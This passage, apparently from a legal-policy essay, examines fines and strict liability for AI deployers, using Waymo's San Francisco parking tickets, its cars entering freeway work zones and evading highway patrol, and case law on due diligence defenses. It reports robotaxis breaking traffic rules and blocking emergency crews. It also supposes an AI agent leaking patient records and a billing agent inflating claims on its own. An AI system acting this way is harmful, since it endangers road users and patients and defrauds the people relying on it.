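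The company has also explained why its cars park illegally. The Washington Times (2025) reported that most of the violations happen just after a passenger gets out, and that a car will typically pull into a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. At least some of these violations therefore result from a policy, and Waymo pays the fine as the price of a convenient drop-off, much as the parents in Haifa paid to collect their children late.

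Whether the fine is too low depends on the harm. According to The Washington Times, San Francisco's transit system lost just over two hours of service in 2024 to Waymo cars that parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles. That is not much harm for $65,065 in fines, but it leaves out cyclists who had to swerve out of a blocked bike lane and the time that emergency crews recorded losing to Waymos in their way. The fine may still be about right for an ordinary drop-off. If so, economists would want Waymo to keep stopping illegally wherever the stop is worth more than $115 multiplied by the chance of a ticket. The number of tickets would rise with the number of rides whether the fine was well chosen or far too small.

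Some of the blame may belong to the city. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, argues that San Francisco has given so much of its curb to private cars that a robotaxi can rarely stop legally near its passenger's destination. He accuses the city of making a fortune from the fleets instead of redesigning its streets. If he is right, the tickets fit the third *Holdridge* factor poorly, because the street makes the standard nearly impossible to meet. But human taxi drivers face the same curbs and fines, and Waymo can ask a passenger to walk half a block, which most people can do. More loading zones would help both kinds of taxi.

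### Repeated violations at the same curb

At 85 North Point Street, a block from the tourist attractions of Pier 39, Waymo's cars got 577 tickets, or about one a day. They received another 369 two blocks away, outside a parking garage at 150 Beach Street, and 288 on Drumm Street in the financial district. These three places account for about 15 percent of all the tickets.

A person ticketed every morning at the same address would soon park somewhere else, but a robotaxi doesn't learn from tickets. In November 2026 someone filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a ticket still on its windshield. The fleet's behavior changes only when someone at the company connects the tickets to the software or the map and fixes the problem there, but a single edit can then correct every car at once.

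At the average fine, the tickets at North Point Street cost about $66,000. Removing that address from the places where cars may stop would presumably have cost far less, so the high total is a little surprising. Perhaps passengers valued the spot enough to justify the fines, or perhaps the people who paid the tickets never spoke to the people who maintained the map. The totals also don't show when the tickets were issued, so Waymo may have fixed the problem after the 577th ticket.

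The same pattern appears in Austin on a smaller scale. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, using records obtained by The Wall Street Journal, reports 83 parking tickets and $9,325 in fines between the service's arrival in 2024 and July 2026. Sixty-four of the tickets were for stopping in tow-away zones. The Next Web takes this as a sign of a system-level bug, but it could equally be a deliberate setting that allows short stops there, as in San Francisco. A prosecutor who had to prove negligence would need to find out which it was, whereas Austin bills the vehicle's owner either way. A Waymo spokesperson said of the tickets, "We do not expect different treatment."

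A flat fine is the same for the first ticket at an address as for the 577th, even though the company has had far more opportunity to fix the problem by then. Nobody could have expected Waymo to foresee every confusing curb in San Francisco, but by the tenth ticket at North Point Street it had all the information it needed. A city could charge the ordinary fine at first and a much higher one if the fleet was still stopping illegally at the same address a month later, which would give the company a good reason to review its tickets.

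### Why the effect of the fines is hard to isolate

Nobody can tell from these records how Waymo would have parked without fines. The Haifa study included four day-care centers that never introduced a fine, but San Francisco has no comparable group of robotaxis exempt from fines. Waymo also kept changing its software, service area and fleet size, and any of these changes could have hidden an effect of the fines.

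Enforcement also differs between cities, so a fleet's ticket count depends partly on how many parking officers a city employs. San Francisco issued about 100 times as many tickets to Waymo as Austin did, in less time. The number of tickets per car would match only if Waymo served Austin with about a dozen cars. The gap more likely comes from differences in the streets and in how often officers patrol them than from a difference in the cars.

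Nearly all the evidence is also about one company, Waymo, which a California State Assembly background paper describes as the only one with a deployment permit in the state. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which can pay almost any parking fine, and press coverage of its tickets names it. A smaller operator might respond more to the fine and less to the publicity.

San Francisco could learn more at little cost by doubling the fine at half of the 20 addresses where robotaxis get the most tickets, leaving it unchanged at the other half, and comparing the two groups six months later. If Waymo's cars avoided only the addresses with the doubled fine, the city would know that the size of the fine mattered. If nothing changed in either group, raising fines by about that much would probably not help.

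### Notices, school buses and blocked ambulances

Parking officers patrol for illegally parked cars, but police see only a small share of moving violations. When a driverless car commits one in California, police can only issue a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the California DMV's instructions to the industry, says that an officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.

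There seems to be no public count yet of the notices police have issued since July, and no published account of what followed any of them. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a plan to make companies report both the notices they receive and the miles they drive. Together these would give a rate of notices per mile, which the parking records cannot provide. The rate would still depend on how willing officers are to issue notices. An officer may not bother to fill in a form that leads to no fine, so a low rate could mean either good driving or discouraged police.

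Some moving violations are far more serious than stopping in a tow-away zone. Waymo's cars have drawn criticism in numerous states for illegally passing school buses, according to The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. Drivers must stop for a school bus because a child may run out from behind it. Usually no child does, so a car can break this rule many times before anyone gets hurt. The violations occurred in several states, which suggests that the fault lay in software the cars share rather than in the layout of one street.

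The same article mentions Waymos in Texas that blocked emergency medical vehicles on their way to a shooting. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, warned robotaxi companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. The companies had until the end of the month to make changes, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). California then went further with a new rule that will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

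California, which took fines out of Assembly Bill 1777, has now adopted one for a particular violation. The fine is fairly sensible because it applies only if a company takes too long to move a stalled car. A company may be unable to prevent every stall in front of a fire engine, but it can pay people to drive or tow the car away. This answers Lord Evershed's objection in *Lim Chin Aik*, since the defendant can always do something to comply. But the limit is 30 minutes, which is a very long time to hold up an ambulance, and a company that cleared every car in 25 minutes would pay nothing.

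### The freeway order of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on November 11. The order became public six days later, which is why some reports seem to give the later date. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its commercial permit. A DMV spokesman said that the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made their freeway driving an imminent hazard. Associated Press'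 *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The department cited the incidents, and it is unclear whether any officer had issued a notice about them.

Waymo went further than the order required and also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its cars ran as usual on city streets. The company said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with officials to resume the service.

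Almost a million dollars in parking fines over a year and a half led to steady payments and a promise to improve, but the number of tickets kept rising. By contrast, one permit restriction coincided with changes in four states within a week. This fits the economic argument. Losing access to freeways makes many trips slower and some not worth offering, while the parking fines average only cents per ride.

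The order does not deserve all the credit for this, however. Waymo had no choice in California, but elsewhere it may have been worried about hitting a road worker, about other states' regulators, or about the video. A responsible company would react differently to a car in a construction zone than to one in a tour bus space, even if no law punished either, because the first is far more likely to kill someone.

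Waymo cars had also driven into freeway work zones the previous spring, on May 18, and the company paused its freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In November the DMV said the problem had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

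By the autumn, Waymo had lost months of freeway business over construction zones, had gone through a recall, and knew that the DMV could restrict its permit. It had about as strong a reason to solve the problem as any fine could give it, yet three of its cars drove into a closed work zone on the same day. A penalty can make a company spend more on a fix, but it doesn't show whether the fix works. When the fix fails and the danger is serious, taking the cars off the road, unlike fining the company, protects people until the problem is solved.

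Like any permit restriction in California, the order ends when the problem is resolved, and Waymo faces no further penalty for the cars that entered the work zone in November. A fine for each incursion would have complemented the order and let the state respond to the first one, before there was a pattern large enough to justify closing the freeways to Waymo.

### Crash rates and rule compliance

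Waymo's main answer to its critics is its crash record. The company has found that its driverless cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and Potter also reports its figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. If these reductions hold up as the service expands, replacing human drivers with Waymos will prevent many injuries, whether or not the cars park legally.

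A driverless fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still break more rules. Many human crashes happen because someone was drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A driverless car that avoids all four will crash less, even if its map sends it to the wrong curb every day. Most parking rules are there to keep buses moving, leave spaces for disabled drivers and serve other purposes that crash rates don't measure.

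Breaking a rule is also sometimes less dangerous for a car that can see in every direction. A robotaxi that reliably detects cyclists might make an illegal U-turn with little risk. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars once famous for their caution making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard when a light turned green. One San Francisco driver saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. Driving like this may increase violations without increasing crashes. It could even prevent some crashes if it makes the cars less of an obstacle to impatient drivers behind them, though Bindley's examples are not enough to establish that.

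The injury figures can also leave out a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. No one was injured on Route 101 on November 5, so the incursion added nothing to Waymo's injury count. Work zones are a tiny part of the miles the cars drive, so a serious fault there could fail to show up in the average until a car hit a crew. The average is a particularly poor guide to freeways, because Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025 and most of the driving behind its comparison was probably on city streets. For the same reason, nobody can use the 82 percent figure to tell whether the freeway order made Californians safer or merely moved them into cars with human drivers.

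No equivalent comparison exists for violations, because nobody records how often people run red lights or pass school buses when no officer or camera is watching. Robotaxis record everything they do. To find out whether they obey the law better than people do, a state could sample their logs and film human drivers at a few hundred junctions. Until someone does this, the claim that driverless cars are more law-abiding than people will rest mostly on their crash record, which doesn't measure how often they break the law.

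A taxi driver who has gone 20 years without a crash still has to pay a fine when she runs a red light, and Waymo's safety record doesn't justify waiving its fines either. But that record is a good reason to be careful with penalties that take its cars off the road, since the people who would have ridden in them will usually travel some other way.

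## The argument from fairness

Even if fines made every driverless fleet obey the law, some philosophers and lawyers would object to imposing them without proof of fault. Their objection concerns justice, so evidence about deterrence cannot answer it. It runs as follows:

1. Punishment expresses blame.
2. A person deserves blame only for something that was her fault.
3. Strict liability punishes some people who were not at fault.
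4. Strict liability is therefore unjust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to make deployers strictly liable has to reject a premise or explain why it does not apply to deployers. John Hasnas of Georgetown University relies on the first two premises when he argues that every crime needs a culpable state of mind, because criminal law exists to punish and "punishment requires blameworthy conduct." Moore (2018), in *The Strictness of Strict Liability*, gives a more detailed test, under which just punishment requires that the defendant's conduct was wrong on its face, that he was culpable on the face of it, and that he had no justification or excuse. Moore calls liability strict if it omits any of these requirements. A traffic court that refused to hear why a robotaxi crossed a solid line to let an ambulance pass would be imposing strict liability, even if an engineer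 had programmed the maneuver on purpose.

### Whether a fine expresses blame

In 1965, the philosopher Joel Feinberg made the best-known case that punishment expresses condemnation. He treated parking tickets as mere penalties, which do not express it, and few people think worse of a neighbor for getting one. If he was right, the first premise is true of prison and most convictions but not of every fine.

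Paul Larkin, a legal researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mostly criticizes strict liability but reaches a similar view of fines. In *Strict Liability Offenses, Incarceration, and the Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*, he complains that such offenses let the state convict people who believed they were obeying the law, and make trials so easy for prosecutors to win that defendants plead guilty just to get a lighter sentence. But he accepts traffic fines, which he compares to a tax or user fee. They are so common that people don't treat them as a disgrace.

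The comparison with taxes goes a little too far. A city that taxes parking garages is happy for people to keep using them, but it fines robots for crossing on red because it wants them to stop. If the fine were only a fee, the city would have no reason to restrict a company that paid promptly and let its robots keep crossing on red. A traffic fine expresses disapproval of the act but implies very little about the character of whoever pays it.

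Larkin returned to the subject in the 2016 Heritage Foundation paper on the "mistaken belief" that all strict liability crimes are morally objectionable. Larkin argues there that legislators do not think everything they punish in this way is immoral, though the title sounds like a defense of strict liability. They may attach a short jail term to a regulatory offense because the police are already on the payroll and a new team of civil inspectors would cost money. They may also hope that officers will take a violation more seriously if it can lead to an arrest. The threat of jail is then poor evidence that the public condemns the conduct. If Larkin is right, it is easier to defend fining people for such offenses and harder to defend jailing them.

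Alexander (2017), in *Is There a Case for Strict Liability?*, concludes that strict liability is never a proper basis for retributive punishment, meaning punishment given because it is deserved. He objects less strongly to using it for other penalties, calling it a very crude way to achieve deterrence, which is an objection to its accuracy rather than its justice.

*Strict Liability's Criminogenic Effect* raises the more practical objection that punishing blameless people undermines the law's moral credibility and makes the public less willing to cooperate. That could well happen if courts jailed people for accidents. With driverless cars, the law may lose more respect by doing nothing, as the angry comments on the San Bruno police's post suggest.

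### Fault and the opportunity to obey

H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, called strict liability "odious". In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that the law should not penalize people unless they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. This principle, which does not depend on blame, was his main reason for wanting the law to excuse people who were not at fault. Where the law respects it, people can plan their lives knowing that they will avoid punishment if they choose to comply.

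Lim Chin Aik had no fair opportunity to obey the order that banned him from Singapore, because nobody told him about it. A robotaxi company usually has a good opportunity to comply with the law. It can test its cars for years before launch, correct all of them overnight and keep them away from a junction that confuses them. But it cannot guarantee that no car will ever run a red light. Hart's principle therefore supports penalties for violations that the company could have prevented, but it is less clear whether it supports them for the few that remain when the company has done everything sensible.

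Richard Wasserstrom, in *Strict Liability in the Criminal Law* (1960), suggested that the fault might lie in the earlier decision to enter a risky activity. Nobody has to run a robotaxi company, and anyone who does knows in advance that they will be held liable if the cars break the rules. The usual reply is that society wants productive businesses and should not punish owners who take every reasonable step to comply. California, for example, issues permits for driverless taxis, so it can hardly treat operating them as wrongful.

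The reply defeats Wasserstrom's argument as an account of fault. But his point is still useful for Hart's principle, because a company that knows the rule before it deploys can set aside money for the fines or stay out of the business. That gives it a fair opportunity to avoid the penalty, though not to obey perfectly. That opportunity is worth less to a deployer with no realistic alternative, such as a business in a field where Abbott and Sarch expect that not using AI will be unreasonable.

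Simons (1997), in *When Is Strict Criminal Liability Just?*, thinks that many strict liability laws, probably most, punish people who do not deserve it. But he defends some of them as negligence laws written as specific rules. A legislature could ban careless driving and let juries decide what that means, or it could ban speeding and running red lights. The specific rules are clearer and leave less room for bias, though they also punish some blameless people. In the Minnesota case *State v. Miller*, a court convicted a driver of speeding after he spilled hot coffee on himself and his foot hit the accelerator.

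Simons thinks a rule like this is acceptable if only a very small share of the people it convicts are blameless, with some allowance for the benefits of clarity. He would accept a law that makes liquor stores ask every customer for two forms of identification, but not one that punishes every sale to a minor if many of the sellers it caught had no way of knowing the buyer's age.

By that test, a red-light rule is easier to defend for human drivers than for a careful fleet. Most people who run a red light were distracted or in a hurry. But the restaurant chain in the earlier example bought better software and left 2,000 crossings a year only because preventing them would have cost more than the harm they did. If reasonable care means taking every precaution that is worth its cost, the chain was not negligent about any of the 2,000, and it pays every fine from then on without being at fault.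 As a deployer improves, Simons would have to call a larger share of its fines undeserved.

The chain knows that about 2,000 crossings on red are coming, while no human driver knows this about her own mistakes. But foresight of an overall number is weak evidence of fault. Every driver can predict that she will make some mistake over a lifetime of driving, and nobody blames her for getting into the car. A driver who decided in January to run 20 red lights during the year would be at fault every time, but the chain has not chosen any particular crossing to make on red. Foresight is much stronger evidence of fault when the deployer can tell where the next violation will happen, as Waymo could at 85 North Point Street long before its cars got their 577th ticket there.

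### Two careful deployers, one of them unlucky

Suppose two companies rent the same delivery robots, run the same tests and monitor their fleets equally closely. One evening, the low sun blinds the first company's robot at a traffic signal. The robot crosses on red, and an officer writes a $200 ticket. Ten minutes later, after a cloud has covered the sun, the second company's robot stops at the same signal.

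Neither company deserves more blame than the other, yet the state punishes only one. Philosophers call it moral luck when events outside a person's control affect how much others blame her. The law allows a good deal of moral luck. A reckless driver who kills a pedestrian gets a longer sentence than one who narrowly misses, although they drove equally badly. Simons thinks a theory of just deserts may be able to accept this, because both drivers were at fault and luck affects only the amount of punishment. But both companies were careful, and luck determines whether the state punishes them at all.

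Simons raises a difficulty for his own view. A seller who negligently distributes an adulterated drug might get six months in prison, or two years if somebody dies. If bad luck can add 18 months to that seller's sentence, it seems odd that it cannot justify a simple fine for a seller who was not negligent. He answers that a theory based on culpability has to limit the role of luck somewhere, and that making someone a convicted criminal may be a more serious step than lengthening a criminal's sentence. That is a reasonable place for the limit, but a $200 civil penalty involves no conviction, so the limit gives little protection from it.

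Luck also matters less as a fleet grows. If violations are independent of each other, a company that expects 100 tickets a year at $200 each will pay between about $16,000 and $24,000 in 19 years out of 20. A company that expects one ticket a year has a 37 percent chance of getting none and a 26 percent chance of getting two or more. Equally careful companies will therefore pay similar amounts if their fleets are large, but could pay quite different amounts if their fleets are small. The exception is a faulty software update, which can cause hundreds of violations at one company in a day. A due diligence defense would spare careful companies of any size.

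### When prison is possible

The fairness argument is strongest when someone could go to prison. In the 1980s, British Columbia imposed a mandatory prison term for driving with a suspended license, even if the driver didn't know about the suspension, for example because the letter from the licensing office never arrived.

In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada struck the provision down. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference*, the court held that a law offends the principles of fundamental justice if it can convict someone who "has not really done anything wrong." But the court rejected the wider claim that absolute liability is always unconstitutional, holding that such a law violates the constitutional right to liberty only if it also carries a prison sentence. It said administrative convenience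 could excuse such a violation only in exceptional conditions, such as war or an epidemic.

The decision soon affected much more serious crimes. In *Some Reflections on Re BC Motor Vehicle Act*, Frank Iacobucci, who later joined the court, recounts how the court relied on the decision two years later in a murder case. A man had taken part in an armed robbery, thinking he had made his accomplice unload the gun, but the accomplice shot a customer dead. The court struck down the rule that made the man a murderer even if he could not have foreseen the death.

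Larkin wants American courts to reach a similar result through the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. He quotes the law professor Herbert Packer, who argued that if a legislature finds it too burdensome for courts to hear claims of innocence, it should settle for a lighter sanction than prison. American courts have not gone that far, as the DeCosters' prison terms show.

A company that deploys AI cannot go to prison, but its executives can if a statute makes responsible officers criminally liable. A legislature that creates a strict liability offense for AI violations should therefore exclude prison for everyone, including officers. It should also say what happens when an individual deployer fails to pay a fine, because in some legal systems an unpaid fine leads to jail.

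### When the penalty is a fine

European human rights law tolerates strict liability more than the Canadian decision might suggest. *Salabiaku v. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1988, began in July 1979, when Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Zaire. He couldn't find it and instead took a padlocked trunk with no name on it, although an airline official had warned him that it might contain prohibited goods. Customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later, a parcel of food with his name on it arrived in Brussels.

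A French appeals court acquitted Salabiaku of importing drugs because he might have believed that the trunk was his. It still upheld a fine of 100,000 francs for smuggling, since customs law held anyone in possession of smuggled goods liable. He could avoid liability only by proving an event that he could neither have foreseen nor avoided. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his right to the presumption of innocence. It said that states may, under certain conditions, penalize "a simple or objective fact" without regard to intent or negligence. But they must keep presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and on the defendant's chance to defend himself. A Danish high court, in a passage that Lexploria reproduces, later found nothing in the judgment that ruled out strict liability fines.

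The French government argued that people in Salabiaku's position do not commit the offense themselves but "answer for it before the courts." That describes an AI deployer rather well. When a restaurant chain's robot crosses the street on red, the chain answers for an offense it did not itself commit.

Salabiaku's case is a weaker precedent for punishing the faultless than the judgment's wording suggests, because the French judges came close to finding him careless. They pointed out that he had ignored a warning and could have checked the trunk. Punishing a deployer that had no warning and had checked everything it could would be harder to justify. The deployer could try to prove that the violation was unavoidable, for example because a hacker had taken over the robot, but a software error that good testing missed would probably not count as unavoidable.

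### When the defendant is a company

A company cannot suffer emotionally from a conviction, and it exists only because the law allows people to create it. Its shareholders usually bought their shares knowing they might lose money. Libman notes in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?* that in Canada a corporation has no liberty interest of its own, although it may still argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional. These points weaken the fairness argument when the deployer is a company like Waymo, but much less when it is a clinic owned by two doctors, who would pay the fine out of their own income.

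The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, nevertheless required fault in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), a case about a landlord with around 163,000 homes. The company had stored tenants' identity, tax and health insurance records in an electronic archive. Berlin's data protection authority could not tell whether the company needed the records or had safeguards to ensure that it would delete them. The authority asked the company to erase them by the end of 2017, and the company replied that this was technically and legally impossible. In 2019 the authority fined it 14,385,000 euros for intentionally breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

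According to the court's press release, *Only a wrongful infringement of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023), an authority may fine an organization only if the organization broke the regulation intentionally or negligently. The court thus rejected strict liability for companies that use personal data, even though the defendant was a large corporation and the fine was administrative.

The standard of fault is low, however. PwC's *Imposition of a fine only in case of wrongful infringement* explains that a company is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct broke the law, whether or not it knew. Managers need not have taken part in the violation or known about it. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, adds that the violation may have been committed by anyone acting on the company's behalf. The authority therefore doesn't have to find a guilty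 executive, which is often the hardest part of proving corporate fault.

The ruling interprets one regulation and does not establish a general principle that companies may never be fined without fault. Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent, and it allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is a very different penalty from a $200 traffic fine. Still, the decision is a warning to legislators who assume that fault doesn't matter when the defendant is a company and nobody gets a criminal record.

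### A clinic that cannot inspect its model

Suppose a European clinic's AI agent sent a patient's records to the wrong insurer, and the clinic had no way to inspect the model. If a receptionist had carelessly sent the records, the data protection authority could have treated her negligence as the clinic's. An AI agent cannot be negligent in the legal sense, so the authority would probably have to look for carelessness in how the clinic had set up the agent.

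A clinic that let the agent email any file to any address without checks would have trouble denying negligence. A clinic that limited the agent to a list of known insurers, reviewed a sample of its messages each week and had never seen it make a mistake would have a good defense. Under a strict rule, both clinics would pay. Hart's principle supports the European result, because the clinic had an opportunity to restrict the agent but not to improve its judgment.

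The judges in the older cases would have had less sympathy for the clinic. Baron Parke would have told it to get a warranty from its supplier, though a large software company has little reason to grant one. Chief Justice Taft, on his reasoning in *Balint*, would have put protecting innocent patients ahead of sparing an innocent clinic. But the fine goes to the state and does not compensate the patient whose records leaked, so his reasoning justifies the fine only if it makes later leaks less likely. That is doubtful when the clinic could neither see nor prevent the error.

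### Human drivers and robotaxis

*What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes human drivers and driverless cars as being in "two different legal realities." Suppose the speed limit on a California road drops from 45 to 35 miles per hour, and a parked truck hides the sign. A woman drives past at 45, and a police officer gives her a ticket. The next day, a robotaxi passes at the same speed because its map still has the old limit. The officer can send the company a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine.

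Anyone who accepts the objection to strict liability should think the driver's fine is unjust. But as long as the state fines her, it is also unfair to let the company off for the same violation. The company had a better opportunity to obey. The driver had a few seconds to see a sign behind a truck, while the company could have checked its map against the county's records, and other cars in its fleet may have driven past the sign before the truck arrived. If she drives a taxi that competes with the robotaxi, fining only her also gives the company a small commercial advantage.

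A legislature could make the two cases equal by requiring proof of fault against human drivers too. The state would then have to show in every speeding case that the driver should have noticed the sign, and many careless drivers would go unpunished. Simons's defense of traffic rules is a good reason not to do this, since most of the people those rules catch probably were careless. The alternative is to fine the company on the same terms as the driver. Fairness then supports making deployers strictly liable, at least for violations where human drivers already are.

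Someone could object that the two violations differ because a human driver's ticket usually reflects inattention and a software error does not. But the court will fine the driver whose view was blocked even though she was paying attention. Another objection is that equal fines would burden the two unequally, since $200 may be a day's wages for her and almost nothing for the company. That is true, but it is a reason to fine the company more, not to exempt it.

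Equal treatment supports strict liability only where the law is already strict with people. A hospital clerk who makes an honest billing mistake does not commit fraud, so equal treatment would also protect the hospital from liability for fraud when its AI agent makes such a mistake. German authorities can fine a human driver only for an intentional or negligent violation, so it would be unfair to fine the operator of a driverless shuttle without proving intent or negligence.

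## Liability with a due diligence defense

A due diligence defense would answer much of the fairness objection, because a deployer that proved it had taken due care would not be liable. Australian and Canadian courts developed similar defenses long ago, and Britain has since created several corporate crimes that allow a similar one.

### The garbage dump in Sault Ste. Marie

In November 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its garbage. Cherokee buried freshwater springs that fed Cannon Creek and piled garbage on top until the mound came within 20 feet of the creek. A court convicted Cherokee of polluting the creek, and prosecutors charged the city as well. The first court acquitted the city, the second convicted it, the third quashed the conviction and the fourth ordered a new trial.

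The fifth court settled the law in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). Justice Brian Dickson thought that judges had too often treated full *mens rea* and absolute liability as the only choices. He recognized three categories of offense:

1. The prosecution must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.
2. The prosecution proves only the prohibited act, but the defendant can avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable care.
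3. The prosecution proves only the prohibited act, and a defendant who was free of fault is still guilty.

Canadian lawyers reserve the name "strict liability" for the second category and call the third absolute liability. Dickson put public welfare offenses in the second category unless the legislature had clearly chosen another. The prosecution has to prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, while the defendant only has to show that it was probably careful. He thought this was fair because the defendant is usually the only one who knows what it did to prevent the violation, especially if it is a large corporation.

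Dickson also wrote that there was no evidence that absolute liability makes people more careful. He suggested that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution is unlikely to take more. He may be right about precautions, but he overlooks Shavell's point that a careful company can also do less of a risky activity. Dickson added that a defense adds little work for the courts, because they hear evidence of care anyway when they decide the sentence. That argument works well for a pollution offense with a fine of up to $5,000, but poorly for a fixed $200 ticket, where nobody holds a sentencing hearing.

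The city had argued that Cherokee was an independent contractor. Dickson replied that a city "cannot slough off responsibility by contracting out the work." Responsibility depends on whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution occurred. A homeowner who pays for garbage collection is probably not responsible if the collector dumps the bags in a river, but a large corporation that hands industrial waste to an inexperienced local firm probably is. By this test, a restaurant chain that rents delivery robots would be responsible for their crossings if it chooses their routes and hours, but the customer who orders lunch would not be.

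The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the city had not yet tried to prove that it had taken care. Dickson explained that an employer charged over an employee's act must show that it set up "a proper system" to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make the system work. The test applies well to software because it concerns the organization's arrangements rather than the thoughts of whoever committed the act.

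Making a defendant prove its innocence, even partly, is controversial. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences* discusses an Ontario appeal court's ruling that putting this burden on the defendant violated the presumption of innocence. The Supreme Court later overturned that ruling.

### Honest and reasonable mistake

Dickson drew on *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941), a High Court of Australia case in which the defendant was charged with permitting an unlicensed person to drive. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that the prosecution did not have to prove the defendant knew the driver had no license, but that an honest belief, on reasonable grounds, that the driver was licensed would be an excuse. Australian lawyers still use the defense often in traffic cases, according to the law firm Astor Legal.

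The Australian defense requires the defendant to have held a reasonable but mistaken belief. It would protect a fleet manager who checked a driver's license and was fooled by a good forgery. It would do little for a restaurant chain whose robot crossed on red, because nobody at the chain believed anything about that light. Dickson noticed that the earlier cases mostly concerned someone's legal status, such as not having a license, so he made reasonable mistake only one half of the Canadian defense. AI deployers would need the other half, which covers a defendant who took all reasonable steps to avoid "the particular event".

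Canadian courts did not allow every driver even this defense. In a 1976 Ontario case, a driver named Hickey was charged with speeding after relying on a speedometer that turned out to be broken. A lower court set aside his conviction, but the province's Court of Appeal restored it, treating speeding as an absolute liability offense without explaining why. Alberta and Manitoba, however, let judges dismiss a traffic charge if reasonable care could not have prevented the violation.

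A legislature that wanted to treat robotaxi companies and drivers like Hickey equally would have to let both plead due diligence to a speeding charge, or neither. The case for giving deployers a special defense is stronger for new offenses that only deployers can commit, particularly those with heavy penalties.

### Britain's failure-to-prevent offenses

In Britain, a company can be guilty of a crime because someone acting for it paid a bribe, helped a person evade tax or committed fraud. It escapes conviction if it proves it had good enough procedures to prevent such acts. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the newest of these offenses, failure to prevent fraud, which took effect on September 1, 2025.

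The prosecution must first prove that the defendant is a large organization. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large organization meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The prosecution must then prove that an associated person, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, committed a listed fraud offense and intended to benefit the organization or its clients. It does not have to prove that any manager knew about the fraud. The organization is guilty and faces a fine unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none.

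Section 199 does not cover an AI billing agent that starts inflating claims on its own, because the associate must be a person and fraud requires a dishonest state of mind. To use the same structure for AI, a legislature would have to replace the requirement of a guilty associate with a different condition for liability.

A year after the offense took effect, prosecutors had not used it in any publicized case, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). The law firm was not surprised, since large fraud investigations take years. It added that since June 29, 2026, prosecutors have had an easier way to convict a company, by attributing its senior managers' crimes to it. The first case may instead come from shareholders, companies or pressure groups, who can prosecute without official consent, according to Warlow and Clegg's *The Failure To Prevent Fraud Offence* (2026).

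Cases under the older bribery offense have moved slowly. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex economic crime, charged an insurance broker with failing to stop its agents from bribing officials in Ecuador. The agency's press release, *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*, dates the conduct to between 2013 and 2016. *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (Coyle, 2025) reports when the trial will begin. If the broker contests the charge, this will be the first such case the agency has brought before a jury. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* mentions one earlier prosecution, in 2018, of a company that was already dormant. Parliament created the offense in 2010, and lawyers are still waiting for a court to explain properly what "adequate procedures" are.

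### Slabe's proposal for AI

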